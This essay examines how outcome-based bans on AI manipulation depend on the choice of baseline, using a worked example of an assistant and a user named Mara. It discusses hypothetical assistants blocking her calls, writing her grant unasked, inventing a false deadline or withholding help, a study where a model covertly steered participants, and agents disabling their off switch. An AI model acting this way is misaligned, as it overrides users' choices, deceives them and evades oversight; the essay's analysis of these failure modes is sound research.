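# When a ban on manipulating people becomes a duty to maximise their goals: the choice of baseline

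## What does it mean to forbid an AI from making people worse at reaching their goals?

An AI system that answers questions, drafts documents and manages a calendar has a lot of influence over what its user does. Most of that influence is welcome, but people would call some of it manipulation. Developers, legislators and AI safety researchers (who study how to keep AI systems from doing harm) would like to forbid manipulation. One proposal judges influence by its results and forbids an AI from leaving people less able to reach their goals.

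"Less able" has meaning only in comparison with some other situation, which researchers call the baseline. With some baselines, the ban may turn into a duty to steer people towards whatever serves their goals best, which is close to the opposite of what anyone wanted from a ban on manipulation.

### Why go by results?

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most of the proposed definitions into three rough families: influence that bypasses reason, trickery, and pressure. Each family has trouble with cases that nearly everyone would count as manipulation. Definitions based on trickery, for instance, leave out nagging, which tricks nobody. Some philosophers have concluded that no definition will cover every case.

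Everyday usage of "manipulation" doesn't help an engineer much either. According to the post *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, people tend to call an interaction "counsel" if it seems good to them and "manipulation" if it seems bad. An AI that had only this loose distinction could change people's norms a great deal and still classify everything it did as counsel, so engineers want a more exact definition.

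Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, offered a test in the discussion under Stuart Armstrong's post *Knowledge, manipulation, and free will*. Suppose a buyer asks an AI for help choosing shoes, and would end up with blue ones whatever they wanted at the start. Turner thinks the AI is probably manipulating the buyer. A non-manipulative AI would add to the buyer's knowledge and let the purchase depend on the buyer's preferences. Another commenter objected that a shop assistant who says "we only have blue shoes" produces the same pattern, and the statement might be true.

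Turner later tied the example to a rule about results. If an AI never lowers how well people can do at their goals, it cannot manipulate them harmfully, because harmful manipulation would worsen the result for some goal. This version works better for the blue shoes example. Suppose a buyer who shops alone finds the right pair seven times in ten, whatever colour they want. An assistant that pushes every customer towards blue raises that to ten in ten for people who want blue but cuts it to zero for people who want black or brown, and the rule forbids those two losses.

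Now suppose the shop really has only blue shoes. A buyer who wants black had no chance of finding them there, so hearing the truth doesn't reduce their chance, and it may save them an hour. In a shop with black shoes in the back room, the same announcement lowers the buyer's chance from seven in ten to zero. The purchases look the same in both shops, so we can tell the honest seller from the liar only by comparing the buyer's chances with and without the announcement.

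The rule also requires no evidence about what the AI was trying to do. Turner is willing to apply it to simple software tools, and even to hiring decisions.

Some legislators also take results into account. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, point out that the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where these cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Their own experiments at Google DeepMind are another reason to look at results. They ran nine studies on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 participants in the US, the UK and India. Some participants discussed the question with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal of moving them towards one answer. How often the model used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how far it moved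 people's beliefs and behaviour. So, at least in this setting, counting techniques is a poor substitute for measuring effects. However, the studies measured changes of mind, and someone who changes their mind has not necessarily become worse at reaching their goals. The researchers could hardly go further, since it would be unethical to do participants real harm.

Their design also shows how early the baseline problem arises. The control group read information cards, which the researchers had picked to favour one option, instead of talking to the model. The study therefore measured how much more effect a slanted conversation had than slanted reading. A control group that read nothing would have provided a different baseline.

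### The parts of the rule

Turner's rule uses a few terms from research that describes agents mathematically. A *policy* is a complete plan for what an agent does in every situation it could meet. The AI and the person each have one. A *goal* is a *payoff function*, which gives a number to every way things could turn out. For the buyer who wants black shoes, that could be 1 for going home with black shoes and 0 for anything else. The *attainable utility* of a goal is the payoff the person can expect if they pursue that goal, given what the AI does.

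We can calculate how well the buyer would do if they wanted black shoes, then do the same for brown and blue. This gives a number for each goal, so nobody has to know what the buyer actually wants.

The calculation has to use the actual person, gullibility included. A trusting buyer loses everything by the seller's lie, but a buyer who always checks the back room is unaffected. If people were modelled as perfect reasoners, hardly any lie would lower their attainable utility, and the rule would permit nearly all lies. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) makes this explicit. It gives the AI a model of how people with limited rationality behave for each goal they might have, but no belief about which goal they do have. In the paper, a goal is a set of states of the world. A person who has reached the goal scores 1. Otherwise, their score is what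 they can expect to score at the next step, multiplied by a fixed factor below 1. With a factor of 0.9, a goal that someone is certain to reach in two steps scores 0.81.

*Empowerment, corrigibility, etc.* contains the objection that attainable utility treats people as free to choose what they do, when their choices have causes that a capable AI can influence. The objection is serious once the AI can change people's goals, but weaker while the goals stay fixed, because the calculation then needs only a prediction of what the person would do to pursue each goal.

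Write V(AI policy) for the person's attainable utility for some goal when the AI follows a given policy, and b for the attainable utility of the same goal in the baseline situation. The rule is then:

**V(AI policy) ≥ b**

The rule has one such line for every goal in whatever set it protects, and the AI has to satisfy all of them. The set has to include more than the person's actual goal. Otherwise the assistant that pushes everybody towards blue would pass by luck whenever its customer already wanted blue.

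One way to set b is to work out what the person could attain under the *null policy*, which always takes the action "do nothing". Turner instead uses a world in which nobody switches the AI on, and calls the resulting condition non-obstruction. The formula allows either baseline. It needs a number for each goal, and anyone using the rule has to say where those numbers come from.

Turner presents this as a way of thinking about what an AI does to people, not as something to program into one. That modesty seems right. In the discussion of the shoes, one critic pointed out that a test based on what people would have done with other preferences depends on somebody's ability to work that out, and a good manipulator could interfere with that ability too. Turner replied that the definition was his current best way of thinking, and did not promise that it would hold up against an AI built to get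 around it.

### What paternalism is, and why it is the feared result

Paternalism is overriding or steering a person's choices for their own good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, someone acts paternalistically when they interfere with another person's liberty or autonomy, without that person's consent, and only because they believe it will do the person good. Common examples are laws that make motorcyclists wear helmets and doctors who keep a diagnosis from a patient.

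Philosophers also distinguish weak from strong paternalism. A weak paternalist interferes only with the means people choose, and only when those means would defeat their own ends. For example, a weak paternalist will make people wear seatbelts if they really prefer safety to convenience. A strong paternalist thinks people's ends can also be mistaken, and will make a rider wear a helmet even if the rider really prefers feeling the wind to being safe. An AI that took people's goals as given, and overrode their choices to serve those goals, would be a weak paternalist.

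People object to paternalism even when it works. On a Kantian view, denying adults their own decisions treats them as a means to their own good. John Stuart Mill thought a person's own way of arranging their life is best because it is theirs, whether or not it is best in itself. Neither objection is about bad results, so a rule based only on results will miss both. For example, a teacher might manipulate a student into a class that later opens up several careers. If harm to the target were the only thing wrong with manipulation, the teacher would have done nothing wrong. Few philosophers, if any, defend this account of why manipulation is wrong, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation.

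The same disagreement came up under *Knowledge, manipulation, and free will*. One commenter considered whether an AI could avoid manipulation by preserving attainable utility, but doubted it, because such an AI could still manipulate people into having what they want. Another saw nothing wrong with an AI doing that, since people already hire psychotherapists, fitness instructors and teachers to manipulate them into becoming better. But people who hire a fitness instructor have agreed to be pushed, and they wouldn't have agreed if the instructor had turned up uninvited.

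The complaint so far is that the rule permits too much, because it allows an AI to manipulate people for their benefit. The feared result is much worse and depends on the value of b. An AI that leaves people alone complies with the rule when b is low, but breaks it when b is high enough. It could then comply only by steering people, whether or not they have agreed, so a rule meant to stop AI systems from running people's lives would require them to do so.

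### Mara, the grant and the phone call

Suppose Mara has a grant application due, and a friend in trouble is about to phone. Her AI assistant can answer questions, write documents and control her phone. The goals that matter here are finishing the grant and being there for the friend. The table gives made-up numbers for her attainable utility for each goal, out of 100, before the call and then for each of five things the assistant could do.

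| Situation | Finishing the grant | Being there for the friend |
|---|---|---|
| Before the call | 60 | 50 |
| The assistant does nothing | 40 | 80 |
| It answers her questions | 55 | 80 |
| It blocks the call | 75 | 10 |
| It blocks the call and writes the application itself | 90 | 10 |
| It invents a false deadline that panics her | 20 | 80 |

When the assistant does nothing and the call comes through, Mara can expect to score 40 on the grant if she puts the grant first, and 80 on doing well by her friend if she puts her friend first. She cannot count on getting both scores, because each assumes she puts a different goal first. Adding them makes no sense either, unless someone has decided how many points on the grant a point on the friendship is worth.

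Unlike the other rows, the first describes Mara's chances at a moment that is about to pass, and nothing the assistant does can bring them back to 60 and 50 afterwards. If the assistant stays idle, her friend's phone call alone lowers her chances with the grant by 20 points and raises her chances of helping the friend by 30.

The other rows only partly match the everyday meaning of "manipulation". The false deadline is a clear case because it relies on a lie. Blocking the call is less clear. The philosopher Joseph Raz held that manipulation corrupts the way a person decides without changing their options. By that standard, blocking the call is not manipulation, because it removes an option. The scores do not reflect this difference, because they measure how well Mara can do, and either a lie or a blocked call can lower them.

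They also leave out whatever it is worth to her to make the decision herself. In the row with the highest score for the grant, somebody else writes the application and she never learns that there was a decision to make. One could try to fix this by adding "deciding for myself" to her list of goals and scoring that too, but somebody would then have to judge how much her independence counts. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on paternalism observes, once a person's good includes their independence, whether an interference left them better off is no longer simply a matter of fact.

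Even the most innocent-looking action on the list, answering Mara's questions, is hard to classify as helping or harming her without a baseline. When the assistant answers, her score for the grant is 55, which is 15 more than if it did nothing and 5 less than before the phone rang. Whether the assistant left her better or worse placed to finish the application depends on which of these we compare with.

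To fill in b, someone has to decide which situation, if any, counts as "no interference". It could be the world before the call, or the world in which the assistant does nothing. A third candidate, which isn't in the table, is an evening on which Mara never had an assistant and had perhaps turned her phone off herself.

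## When does a ban on making things worse turn into a duty to make them as good as possible?

Mara's chances of finishing the grant are enough to answer this question, so the next few paragraphs leave out her friend. Her score is 20 if the assistant invents a false deadline, 40 if it does nothing, 55 if it answers her questions, 75 if it blocks the call, and 90 if it blocks the call and writes the application itself ("takes over" for short).

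### Where the ban and the duty meet

A *floor rule* permits every action that leaves her score at or above the baseline, b. A *maximising duty* permits only the actions that give her the highest score available, V*. For Mara, V* is 90.

If b equals V*, the floor rule permits only actions that score exactly V*, because no action scores more. The maximising duty permits the same actions. With b at 90, the assistant has to take over, even though the rule is still worded as a ban on leaving Mara below 90.

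Conversely, the rules agree only if b is no higher than V* and no action scores at least b but less than V*. If b is higher than V*, the floor rule permits nothing, whereas a maximising duty always permits something. If some action scores at least b but less than V*, the floor rule permits it and the maximising duty forbids it. Mara's assistant has no option that scores between 75 and 90, so a floor of 80 permits the same actions as a floor of 90. An assistant that could write any fraction of the application would have options all the way up to V*, so the rules would agree only if b equalled V*.

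| Floor on the grant score | What the assistant may do |
|---|---|
| 20 or less | Anything on the list |
| Above 20, up to 40 | Anything except the false deadline |
| Above 40, up to 55 | Answer questions, block the call or take over |
| Above 55, up to 75 | Block the call or take over |
| Above 75, up to 90 | Take over |
| Above 90 | Nothing |

The problem starts well before b reaches 90. Once b is above 40, leaving Mara alone breaks the rule, so a ban on harming her has become a duty to help her. That duty is mild up to 55, because answering her questions is enough. Above 55, the assistant has to block the call, whether or not she wants to talk to her friend. This is steering, even though a score of 75 is still below the best. We can say that a ban has *collapsed* when it permits only what a maximising duty would permit, or when it otherwise forces the AI to steer. Mara's score before the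 phone rang was 60, so the ban has already collapsed if that moment is the baseline.

Ordinary standards can set a floor above the best achievable outcome. *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) defines harm using a "default utility", which works as a floor. One of its examples is a restaurant bill of $100 where custom calls for a 20% tip. If Alice has $30 in her wallet, any tip of $20 or more does the waiter no harm, though $30 would be best for him. If she has only $5, the formula lowers the floor to $5, the best she can do. She then harms the waiter unless she hands over everything, and a tip of $1 counts as a harm of 0.04 on a scale where $100 is worth 1. The same custom therefore works as a floor when Alice has $30 and as a duty to maximise when she can't afford the customary tip.

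The same could happen to an AI whose floor was set when the user was better off. If Mara's laptop dies and no action can bring her back to that floor, the designer has to say what the assistant should do instead. An instruction to get as close to the floor as possible would require the assistant to maximise her goals.

Mara's best available scores are 90 for the grant and 80 for being there for her friend, but no single action gives both. Taking over leaves the friendship at 10, and the actions that keep it at 80 reach at most 55 on the grant. A rule that sets both floors at the maximum therefore forbids every action. Turning it into a maximising duty would require an exchange rate between the two goals. If the floors are instead her scores when the assistant does nothing, 40 and 80, the assistant may stay idle or answer her questions, but the floor on the friendship rules out blocking the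 call.

### Turning the comparison into a number

So far the rule has been a test that an action passes or fails. Engineers often give an AI a number to increase or reduce instead. Several formulas can combine V and b into such a number, and the choice of formula matters as much as the choice of baseline. Here are three for the grant, with b at 40.

| The assistant's action | Score (V) | Improvement (V − b) | Shortfall, max(0, b − V) | Distance between V and b |
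|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answers questions | 55 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Blocks the call | 75 | 35 | 0 | 35 |
| Takes over | 90 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Invents a deadline | 20 | −20 | 20 | 20 |

An AI told to "leave people better off than they would be without you" will take over if it maximises the improvement, V − b, where V is how well off people are and b is the baseline. Subtracting the same baseline from every option's score leaves the options in the same order, whether the baseline is 40, 60 or 90, so it doesn't affect which option the AI chooses, and the AI acts as if it were told to maximise V.

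*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) shows this with a medical trial. An agent that picks the treatment with the largest improvement over no treatment always picks the one with the best recovery rate, because the recovery rate without treatment is the same whichever treatment it picks.

This argument holds only if the AI has no influence over b. If the assistant can change how well Mara would do without its help, it could also raise its score, V − b, by lowering b. For example, it could let her forget how to write an application.

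The shortfall, by contrast, is zero for every action that scores at or above the floor, so an AI that only minimises the shortfall has no reason to prefer taking over to doing nothing. This is the same as the floor rule, provided that some action reaches the floor. If none does, the action with the smallest shortfall is the one with the highest score, so the AI again maximises the score.

When results are uncertain, a floor on the average can miss harm to individuals. Richens and colleagues compare two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a recovery rate of 80%, well above a floor of 50%. But one patient in ten dies from Treatment 2 and would have recovered without it, while Treatment 1 kills nobody. Richens and colleagues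 therefore calculate the shortfall for each possible outcome before averaging, which gives a harm of 0 for Treatment 1 and 0.1 for Treatment 2. They also prove that average improvement always equals average benefit minus average harm. This is 0.3 − 0 for Treatment 1 and 0.4 − 0.1 for Treatment 2, so a formula based only on average improvement scores them equally.

Attainable utility is an average over possible outcomes, so a floor on it would let Mara's assistant gamble with her application if the odds were good enough. Forbidding such gambles requires comparing outcome by outcome, as in the treatment example.

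Comparing outcomes this way leaves open what the default should be. Beckers and colleagues describe a doctor who can prescribe medication or operate. Medication keeps the patient stable, with a utility of 0.5. Surgery brings a complete cure, with a utility of 1, but has a probability p of killing the patient, with a utility of 0. Suppose p is below 0.5, so surgery is better on average. If the default is 1, because the patient finds anything short of full health unacceptable, minimising expected harm also leads to surgery. If the default is 0.5, because the patient has got used to the medication, the medication does no harm and surgery has an expected harm of 0.5p, so the doctor should prescribe the medication. The doctor therefore makes the same choice as a maximiser only with the higher default.

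Developers rarely want an AI that does nothing except avoid harm, so they usually apply the shortfall as a penalty on some other objective. Richens and colleagues multiply it by a number that sets how averse to harm the AI is, then subtract the result from the person's utility. In the case of Mara's grant, taking over has the highest score and no shortfall, so it stays at the top of the table however large the multiplier is. The assistant takes over because it was instructed to maximise her score, and the ban does not prevent it.

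Only distance penalises improvements as well. Doing nothing becomes the best action, and even answering a question loses 15 points. The lie about the deadline is penalised by 20 points, less than blocking the call and much less than writing the application. An AI with this penalty would hardly be paternalistic, but it would also be a poor assistant, and if it had to choose between telling a harmful lie and doing a large favour, it would tell the lie.

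Researchers have built penalties of both kinds, though their aim was to have agents do a task without damaging their surroundings. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) compare two measures. One counts only decreases in what the agent can still reach. The other counts changes in either direction in how well the agent could do on a range of goals. They point out that one can combine either measure with either way of counting. Heitzig and Potham note that such measures concern the agent's own abilities, not those of the people around it.

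Each way of counting had a drawback. In a test where the agent could disable its own off switch, agents penalised only for decreases disabled it when inaction was the baseline. Agents penalised for all changes left the switch alone, but Krakovna and colleagues warn that penalising every change can also get in the way of desirable ones. Applied to people, an agent penalised only for decreases could do Mara an enormous favour she never asked for without penalty, while an agent penalised for all changes would be penalised even for ordinary help.

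These researchers had a good reason to use penalties instead of strict rules. A strict rule against irreversible changes would stop a cooking robot from breaking eggs for an omelette. With penalties, the reward for the omelette can outweigh the penalty for breaking the eggs, while the small gain from a short cut does not outweigh the penalty for breaking a vase. This flexibility is less attractive in a ban on manipulation, because it allows an AI to manipulate someone whenever the task is important enough.

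### Collapse without a high starting point

Even a baseline that looks modest can turn a ban on making things worse into a duty to make them as good as possible, for example when the rule counts losses no matter who causes them.

Suppose a developer writes "do not degrade Mara's chances" and an engineer implements it as "keep the total degradation of Mara's chances as low as possible". The developer's rule restricts only what the assistant does, so the assistant doesn't break it by letting through the friend's call, which lowers Mara's chances by 20 points. Under the engineer's version, the assistant must block the call because those 20 points count as a loss to prevent. How much more it must do depends on the baseline. If losses are measured from the 60 she had before the call, blocking it is enough, but if they are measured from how well she would do if nothing ever got in her way (say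 95), the assistant has to take over.

Mara can also reduce her own chances, for example by picking up the phone or going to bed early. An AI that minimises every loss has to protect her from her own decisions, which is paternalistic.

Robert Nozick drew this distinction for rights, arguing that they limit what people may do and do not set goals for them to promote. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, his natural rights specify what others may not do to a person, rather than what they must do for a person. Pomona College's *Political Philosophy Fall 2019* (2019) applies this to a sheriff who may not kill an innocent person, even to save other innocent people. The sheriff may save the others by permissible means, but has no duty to. These rules would be irrational if the point of the right were to minimise innocent deaths. So a ban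 on degrading people's chances can stay a ban, as long as its author means it as a limit on the AI's own conduct.

Isaac Asimov's "zeroth law", a well-known rule from fiction, gives up this limit. It tells robots not to harm humanity "or, by inaction, allow humanity to come to harm". Richens and colleagues remark that it is unclear whether the inaction clause refers to causing harm by doing nothing or to failing to benefit people. On either reading, a robot can break the law by doing nothing.

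Researchers studying side effects met the same problem when choosing a baseline. If the baseline is the world as it was at the start, an agent has a reason to prevent irreversible changes that it did not cause, such as a person eating their food. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduces a more complex test environment, also criticises this baseline for counting all natural change as a side effect.

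Penalising the AI only for its own effects doesn't solve this, because the false deadline harms Mara only through her panic. If her reactions don't count as the assistant's effects, it isn't penalised for the lie. The post *Overcoming clinginess in impact measures* presents this as a possible fundamental trade-off. An agent that is held responsible for everyone's actions tries to stop people from acting, but if it isn't held responsible for how people react, it can get them to cause harm that it would be penalised for causing itself.

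One commenter on the post was less sure about the first half of this, arguing that freezing people in place is itself a large effect, so an agent held responsible for how people react might avoid undue influence on them. That seems right for some penalties, particularly ones that measure distance from a world where people carry on without the AI. It doesn't apply to an agent that aims only to minimise total losses, because that agent would count a frozen person who loses nothing as a success.

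A low floor can also rise over time. Suppose the rule is that Mara's score must never drop below its highest level so far. The floor starts at 40. The assistant answers her questions, which raises both her score and the floor to 55. An hour later the friend calls back. Letting the call through would lower her score to 45, and blocking it would raise her score to 65. The assistant now has to block the call, which it could have let through if it had been less helpful earlier in the evening. Blocking the call then raises the floor to 65.

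The floor rises whether Mara's score improves through the assistant's help or through luck. Once her score reaches the best value available, the assistant has to keep it there. But the rule doesn't require the assistant to raise her score in the first place. If the assistant never helps and nothing else improves her chances, the floor stays at 40. An assistant that can plan ahead might even refuse to answer the first question, because every improvement makes the rule harder to obey later.

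Heitzig and Potham briefly consider rules of this type for people's power, meaning their ability to attain a wide range of possible goals. An AI could pursue some other aim provided that total human power never decreases, or that it never falls below its starting level. Only the first condition sets a floor that rises as power grows. Heitzig and Potham warn that such conditions may be impossible to satisfy, and they instead analyse an AI that "softly" maximises power. It chooses actions at random, favouring those that lead to more power. At one setting, one extra bit of power doubles an action's odds. They don't want the AI to maximise fully because it might be wrong about what empowers people and because their measure probably misses something important.

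Even so, they expect that their AI might give people false beliefs about how others will behave when the truth would leave everyone less able to attain their goals. A duty to maximise people's goals therefore doesn't safeguard against manipulation, because it favours lying when a lie would help.

Some situations have no neutral action. Suppose Mara's screen has room for one item at the top, and the assistant must put either her draft or the notice of a missed call there. Her grant score will be 60 with the draft on top and 45 with the notice on top. Neither layout is neutral, so a designer may be tempted to compare each with the other. By that comparison, the notice leaves her 15 points worse off, and only the draft is allowed. However many options there are, if harming someone means leaving them worse off than another available action would have, every action except the best one is harmful.

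*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) blocks this route with an extra condition. Roughly, an action harms someone only if an alternative would have led to a better result and the actual result is also below a default value. Neither screen layout harms Mara if the default is 40, but putting the notice on top does if the default is 60. Only the default keeps the ban from turning into a maximising duty, and, as the paper acknowledges, whether something counts as harm depends heavily on which default one chooses.

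An action called "do nothing" does not guarantee a sensible baseline either. Krakovna and colleagues mention an AI driving a car on a winding road. If it does nothing, the car crashes. Compared with a crash, spilling coffee all over the passengers is no loss to anyone, so the ban allows it. With a baseline this bad, the ban permits almost everything. "Keep following the road" would be a better baseline, but nobody has a general method for finding the equivalent in every task.

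### Requiring paternalism and permitting it

With the floor at 40 and only the grant protected, the assistant does not have to block Mara's call, but it may, and it may also write her application without telling her. One could therefore complain that a ban on making people worse off requires paternalism, or only that it permits it, and the two complaints call for different remedies. If the ban requires paternalism, its floor is too high or it has one of the other faults that lead to collapse, whereas a ban that only permits it may have exactly the floor its author wanted.

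Protecting more goals partly helps with this. A floor of 80 on the friendship forbids blocking the call. But suppose the assistant invents a deadline that motivates Mara instead of panicking her. The lie raises her grant score to 70 and leaves the friendship at 80, so both floors permit it. Only a rule against lying, or a protected goal that the lie itself damages, would stop the assistant.

In an example from Richens and colleagues, Alice invests $80 in the stock market, with an expected return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by anything from 0 to 20, make a trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment and return her $80. If the assistant maximises her expected return, it multiplies the investment by 20, which turns a loss of $100 into a loss of $2,000. If it is risk-averse in the standard sense, it never makes the $10 trade,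 and beyond a very small degree of risk aversion it shrinks or cancels the investment to protect her from the market. If it is averse to causing harm, measured against leaving her investment as it is, it never reduces her expected return.

Using "leave it alone" as the baseline removes the pressure to override Alice's choice for the sake of safety. But depending on how averse to harm the assistant is, it may still multiply her investment without asking her first, because the formula gives no weight to whether she agreed.

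A floor also permits plenty of unhelpful behaviour. Moral philosophers have debated this problem when discussing *satisficing consequentialism*, the view that an action is right if its results are good enough, even if not the best possible. That view concerns the total good an action does, not one person's attainable utility, but the same reasoning applies. In *Against Satisficing Consequentialism*, Bradley (2006) examines several versions of the view and argues that each permits people to bring about a less than optimal outcome in order to prevent a better one.

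Suppose Mara's sister offers to help, which would bring the grant score to 75. The assistant turns the sister away and answers a few questions itself, leaving Mara at 55. If the baseline b is fixed at 40, the rule permits this. If b is instead the score Mara could attain with an idle assistant, the sister's offer raises b to 75 and the rule forbids turning her away. But this second baseline still permits the assistant to write the whole application and then delete it, because Mara ends up no worse off than if the assistant had stayed idle.

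One attempt to make satisficing consequentialism less permissive shows how easily the duty to maximise can return. Slater explains in *Satisficing consequentialism still doesn't satisfy* that the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell limits how much willpower a situation can require of a person, and asks people to do at least as much good as they could with the effort they are making. Slater argues that this version avoids the obvious objections but faces a new one. The rule leaves people some freedom because effort is a burden to them, but it would leave an AI very little. Letting a call through and blocking it take a computer about the same effort, so if only the grant counted, the rule would require the assistant to block the call.

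### What would refute the claim that such bans always collapse?

A ban on making things worse doesn't always become a duty to make them as good as possible, as Mara's evening shows. The assistant can leave her alone, and if it does, her score is at least the floor of 40. The floor doesn't rise during the evening, and the rule applies only to the assistant's own actions. The rule forbids the false deadline but allows the assistant to do nothing, answer questions or take over, and no maximising duty would permit all three.

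Someone who expects collapse can fall back on the narrower claim that every *justifiable* baseline leads to it. Arithmetic alone can't refute this. A counterexample would have to be a baseline that people have some reason to accept apart from its convenient result. An AI would have to be able to satisfy it by leaving people alone, in realistic cases with many goals and over long periods. The baseline would also have to forbid clear cases of harmful manipulation. A baseline of zero fails this requirement because it protects no one, although it never forces an AI to steer people. Defending the narrower claim requires showing that every serious candidate is either so high that the AI must steer people or so low that it permits lies like the false deadline.

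The floor of 40 looks like a good candidate, but its justification is open to dispute because it uses an idle assistant as the standard for not harming Mara. She got the assistant because she wanted help, and she could reasonably ask why an assistant that ignores her questions should count as having done her no harm.

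## Is failing to help someone a way of harming them?

Whether Mara's idle assistant has harmed her depends on how harm is defined. The most popular definition among philosophers is the *counterfactual comparative account*, under which an event harms a person if they would have been better off without it. Suppose the assistant ignores Mara's questions, which it would otherwise have answered, and her score for the grant is 40 instead of 55. On this account, the assistant has harmed her.

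The comparison is with what would have happened otherwise, which need not be the best possible outcome. If the assistant would otherwise have written the whole application, ignoring her left her 50 points worse off. If it would otherwise have given her the false deadline, ignoring her left her 20 points better off and counts as a benefit. The baseline therefore depends on how the agent tends to behave, so a generous assistant harms people whenever it does a little less than usual, and a malicious one benefits them by holding back.

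### Batman's golf clubs

The best-known objection comes from Ben Bradley. In his example, Batman buys golf clubs to give to Robin but then keeps them. (Hanna (2016), in *Harm*, discusses a version in which the Joker talks Batman into keeping them.) Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the account implies that Batman harmed him by keeping them, but most people would say that Robin just missed out on a present.

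People usually think it is worse to harm someone than to fail to benefit them, and a ban on harm relies on that difference. Under this account, however, an AI that was about to do someone a favour could not change its mind without breaking the ban. Bradley thought this problem and another described below were serious enough to justify abandoning the concept of harm. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* quotes his verdict that harm is "a Frankensteinian jumble" and that philosophers should replace it with better-behaved notions.

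Feit (2017), in *Harming by Failing to Benefit*, accepts the conclusion that Bradley finds absurd, which is that Batman harms Robin by preventing a benefit. Feit thinks we can explain away the contrary intuition, and adds that his view is compatible with many views about how much harm matters morally. *Feit on the normative importance of harm* (2023) argues that this defence fails. Even if it succeeds, it is little use to someone writing a ban, who would still have to separate the harms an AI must not cause from those it may. They would probably draw the line about where most people already distinguish harming from failing to benefit.

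Purves (2019), in *Harming as making worse off*, tries to keep the distinction between harming and failing to help by adding a condition. An event harms someone only if it *makes* them as well or badly off as they are, rather than merely *allowing* it. Someone who rolls a bowling ball makes the pins fall, while a friend who refrains from tripping the bowler merely allows it. The Joker harms Robin if he takes the clubs from Robin's porch after Batman has delivered them, but Batman does not harm Robin by putting his own clubs away in his garage instead of delivering them. Purves adapts Fiona Woollard's theory of making and allowing, which depends partly on who owns what and so already contains some judgement about what people are entitled to.

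The philosophers Jens Johansson and Olle Risberg replied with another golf story. Batman has two sets of clubs, one very good and one even better. He gives Robin the very good set, but would otherwise have given him the better one. Robin is as well off as he is because of the gift, and he would have been better off without it, so Purves's account counts it as a harm. If Batman had kept both sets, he would only have allowed Robin to go without, which the account does not count as a harm. An AI that followed this definition would have a reason to help people completely or not at all. If Mara's assistant would otherwise have written her application, it would harm her by answering her questions but not by ignoring them.

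In their second case, Batman throws a dart. Robin gets $100,000 if it hits a board, $101,000 if it hits a thin ring around the board, and nothing if it misses both. Batman can hit the board, but he isn't good enough to hit the ring on purpose. He aims for the board and hits it. If he had missed it, he would have hit the ring by accident. Both Purves's account and the original one imply that Batman harmed Robin, even though Batman did the best he could for him. In the notation of the floor rule, b is $101,000 and V* is $100,000, so even a maximiser would break the ban.

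Johansson and Risberg also propose a test that seems hard to reject. If one action would do a person no harm, then another action that leaves them very well off, and much better off than the first, also does them no harm. Purves's account fails this test, and the original account fails it in a variant of the darts case. A floor rule passes if it uses the same baseline for every action, because anything that scores higher than a permitted action is also above the floor. The other accounts fail because they compare each action with its own substitute, which gives every action a different baseline. This is a good reason to fix the baseline b before looking at what the AI might do.

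### Comparing with the past, or not comparing at all

One way to set the baseline is to use how the person was doing before. Robin had no clubs before Batman's decision and has none after it, so by this baseline Batman did him no harm. But Immerman, in *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, describes a doctor who slows the decline of a patient with a worsening disease. The patient is worse off after the treatment than before it, so by this baseline the treatment harmed the patient. Medical researchers avoid this mistake by comparing treated patients with untreated ones.

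We could try to repair the comparison by counting only the decline that an action causes. In Immerman's counterexample, a passer-by pushes a pedestrian out of the path of a car, and the pedestrian falls and skins a knee. The push caused the injury, and the pedestrian was fine a moment earlier, but it would be odd to say that the passer-by had harmed them overall. To explain why, we have to consider what would have happened without the push.

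Not everyone has abandoned the view that to harm someone is to make them worse off than they were before. Unruh's *A Hybrid Account of Harm* combines a comparative account with a non-comparative one. In a doctoral thesis, Unruh counts both a loss of well-being and a bad condition as harms, and defends the before-and-after comparison as more plausible than the counterfactual one.

Non-comparative accounts define harm as causing a bad condition. Elizabeth Harman's version lists pain, mental or physical discomfort, disease, deformity, disability and death. This avoids counting the Batman case as harm, since having no golf clubs isn't on the list. It also fits the idea that preventing and relieving harm seems to matter more than providing benefits, even larger ones. Shiffrin (2012) uses this idea in *Harm and Its Moral Significance* to argue against treating harm and benefit as symmetrical.

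Defining harm as putting someone in a state that is bad in itself gives only weak protection against manipulation. Richens and colleagues point out that a thief who steals half of someone's lottery winnings has harmed them, even though having half a jackpot isn't bad. They also suspect that anyone who calls a state bad in itself has to pick a level of well-being below which states are bad. That level would be another low floor, and a con artist who left every victim comfortable would not count as harming them.

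### Doing nothing as the neutral case

The other serious problem Bradley raises is preemption, which arises when a harmful act replaces something worse. In an example Immerman takes from the literature, an angry man who has been practising anger management chokes a philosopher. Without that practice, he would have dismembered him. The philosopher is therefore better off than if the choking had not occurred, so the counterfactual comparative account implies that the choking did not harm him.

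Immerman concludes that a good baseline has to be neutral, and proposes that an action harms someone if it leaves them worse off than if the agent had done nothing to them. By this test, the choking is a harm, but Batman's decision to keep the clubs is not. Immerman also thinks neglecting a pet can be very wrong without being a harm, because harm is only one of the things that can make conduct wrong. Likewise, Mara can be right to complain about an assistant that ignores her, even though it hasn't harmed her. Developers could then keep the ban on harm narrow and impose a separate duty to answer questions.

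Almost everything an agent does affects other people slightly, so Immerman considers reading "doing nothing" as "doing virtually nothing", or as "neither harming nor benefiting". An engineer could not use the second reading, because it relies on the concept of harm, which the baseline is supposed to define.

### What usually happens and what people owe each other

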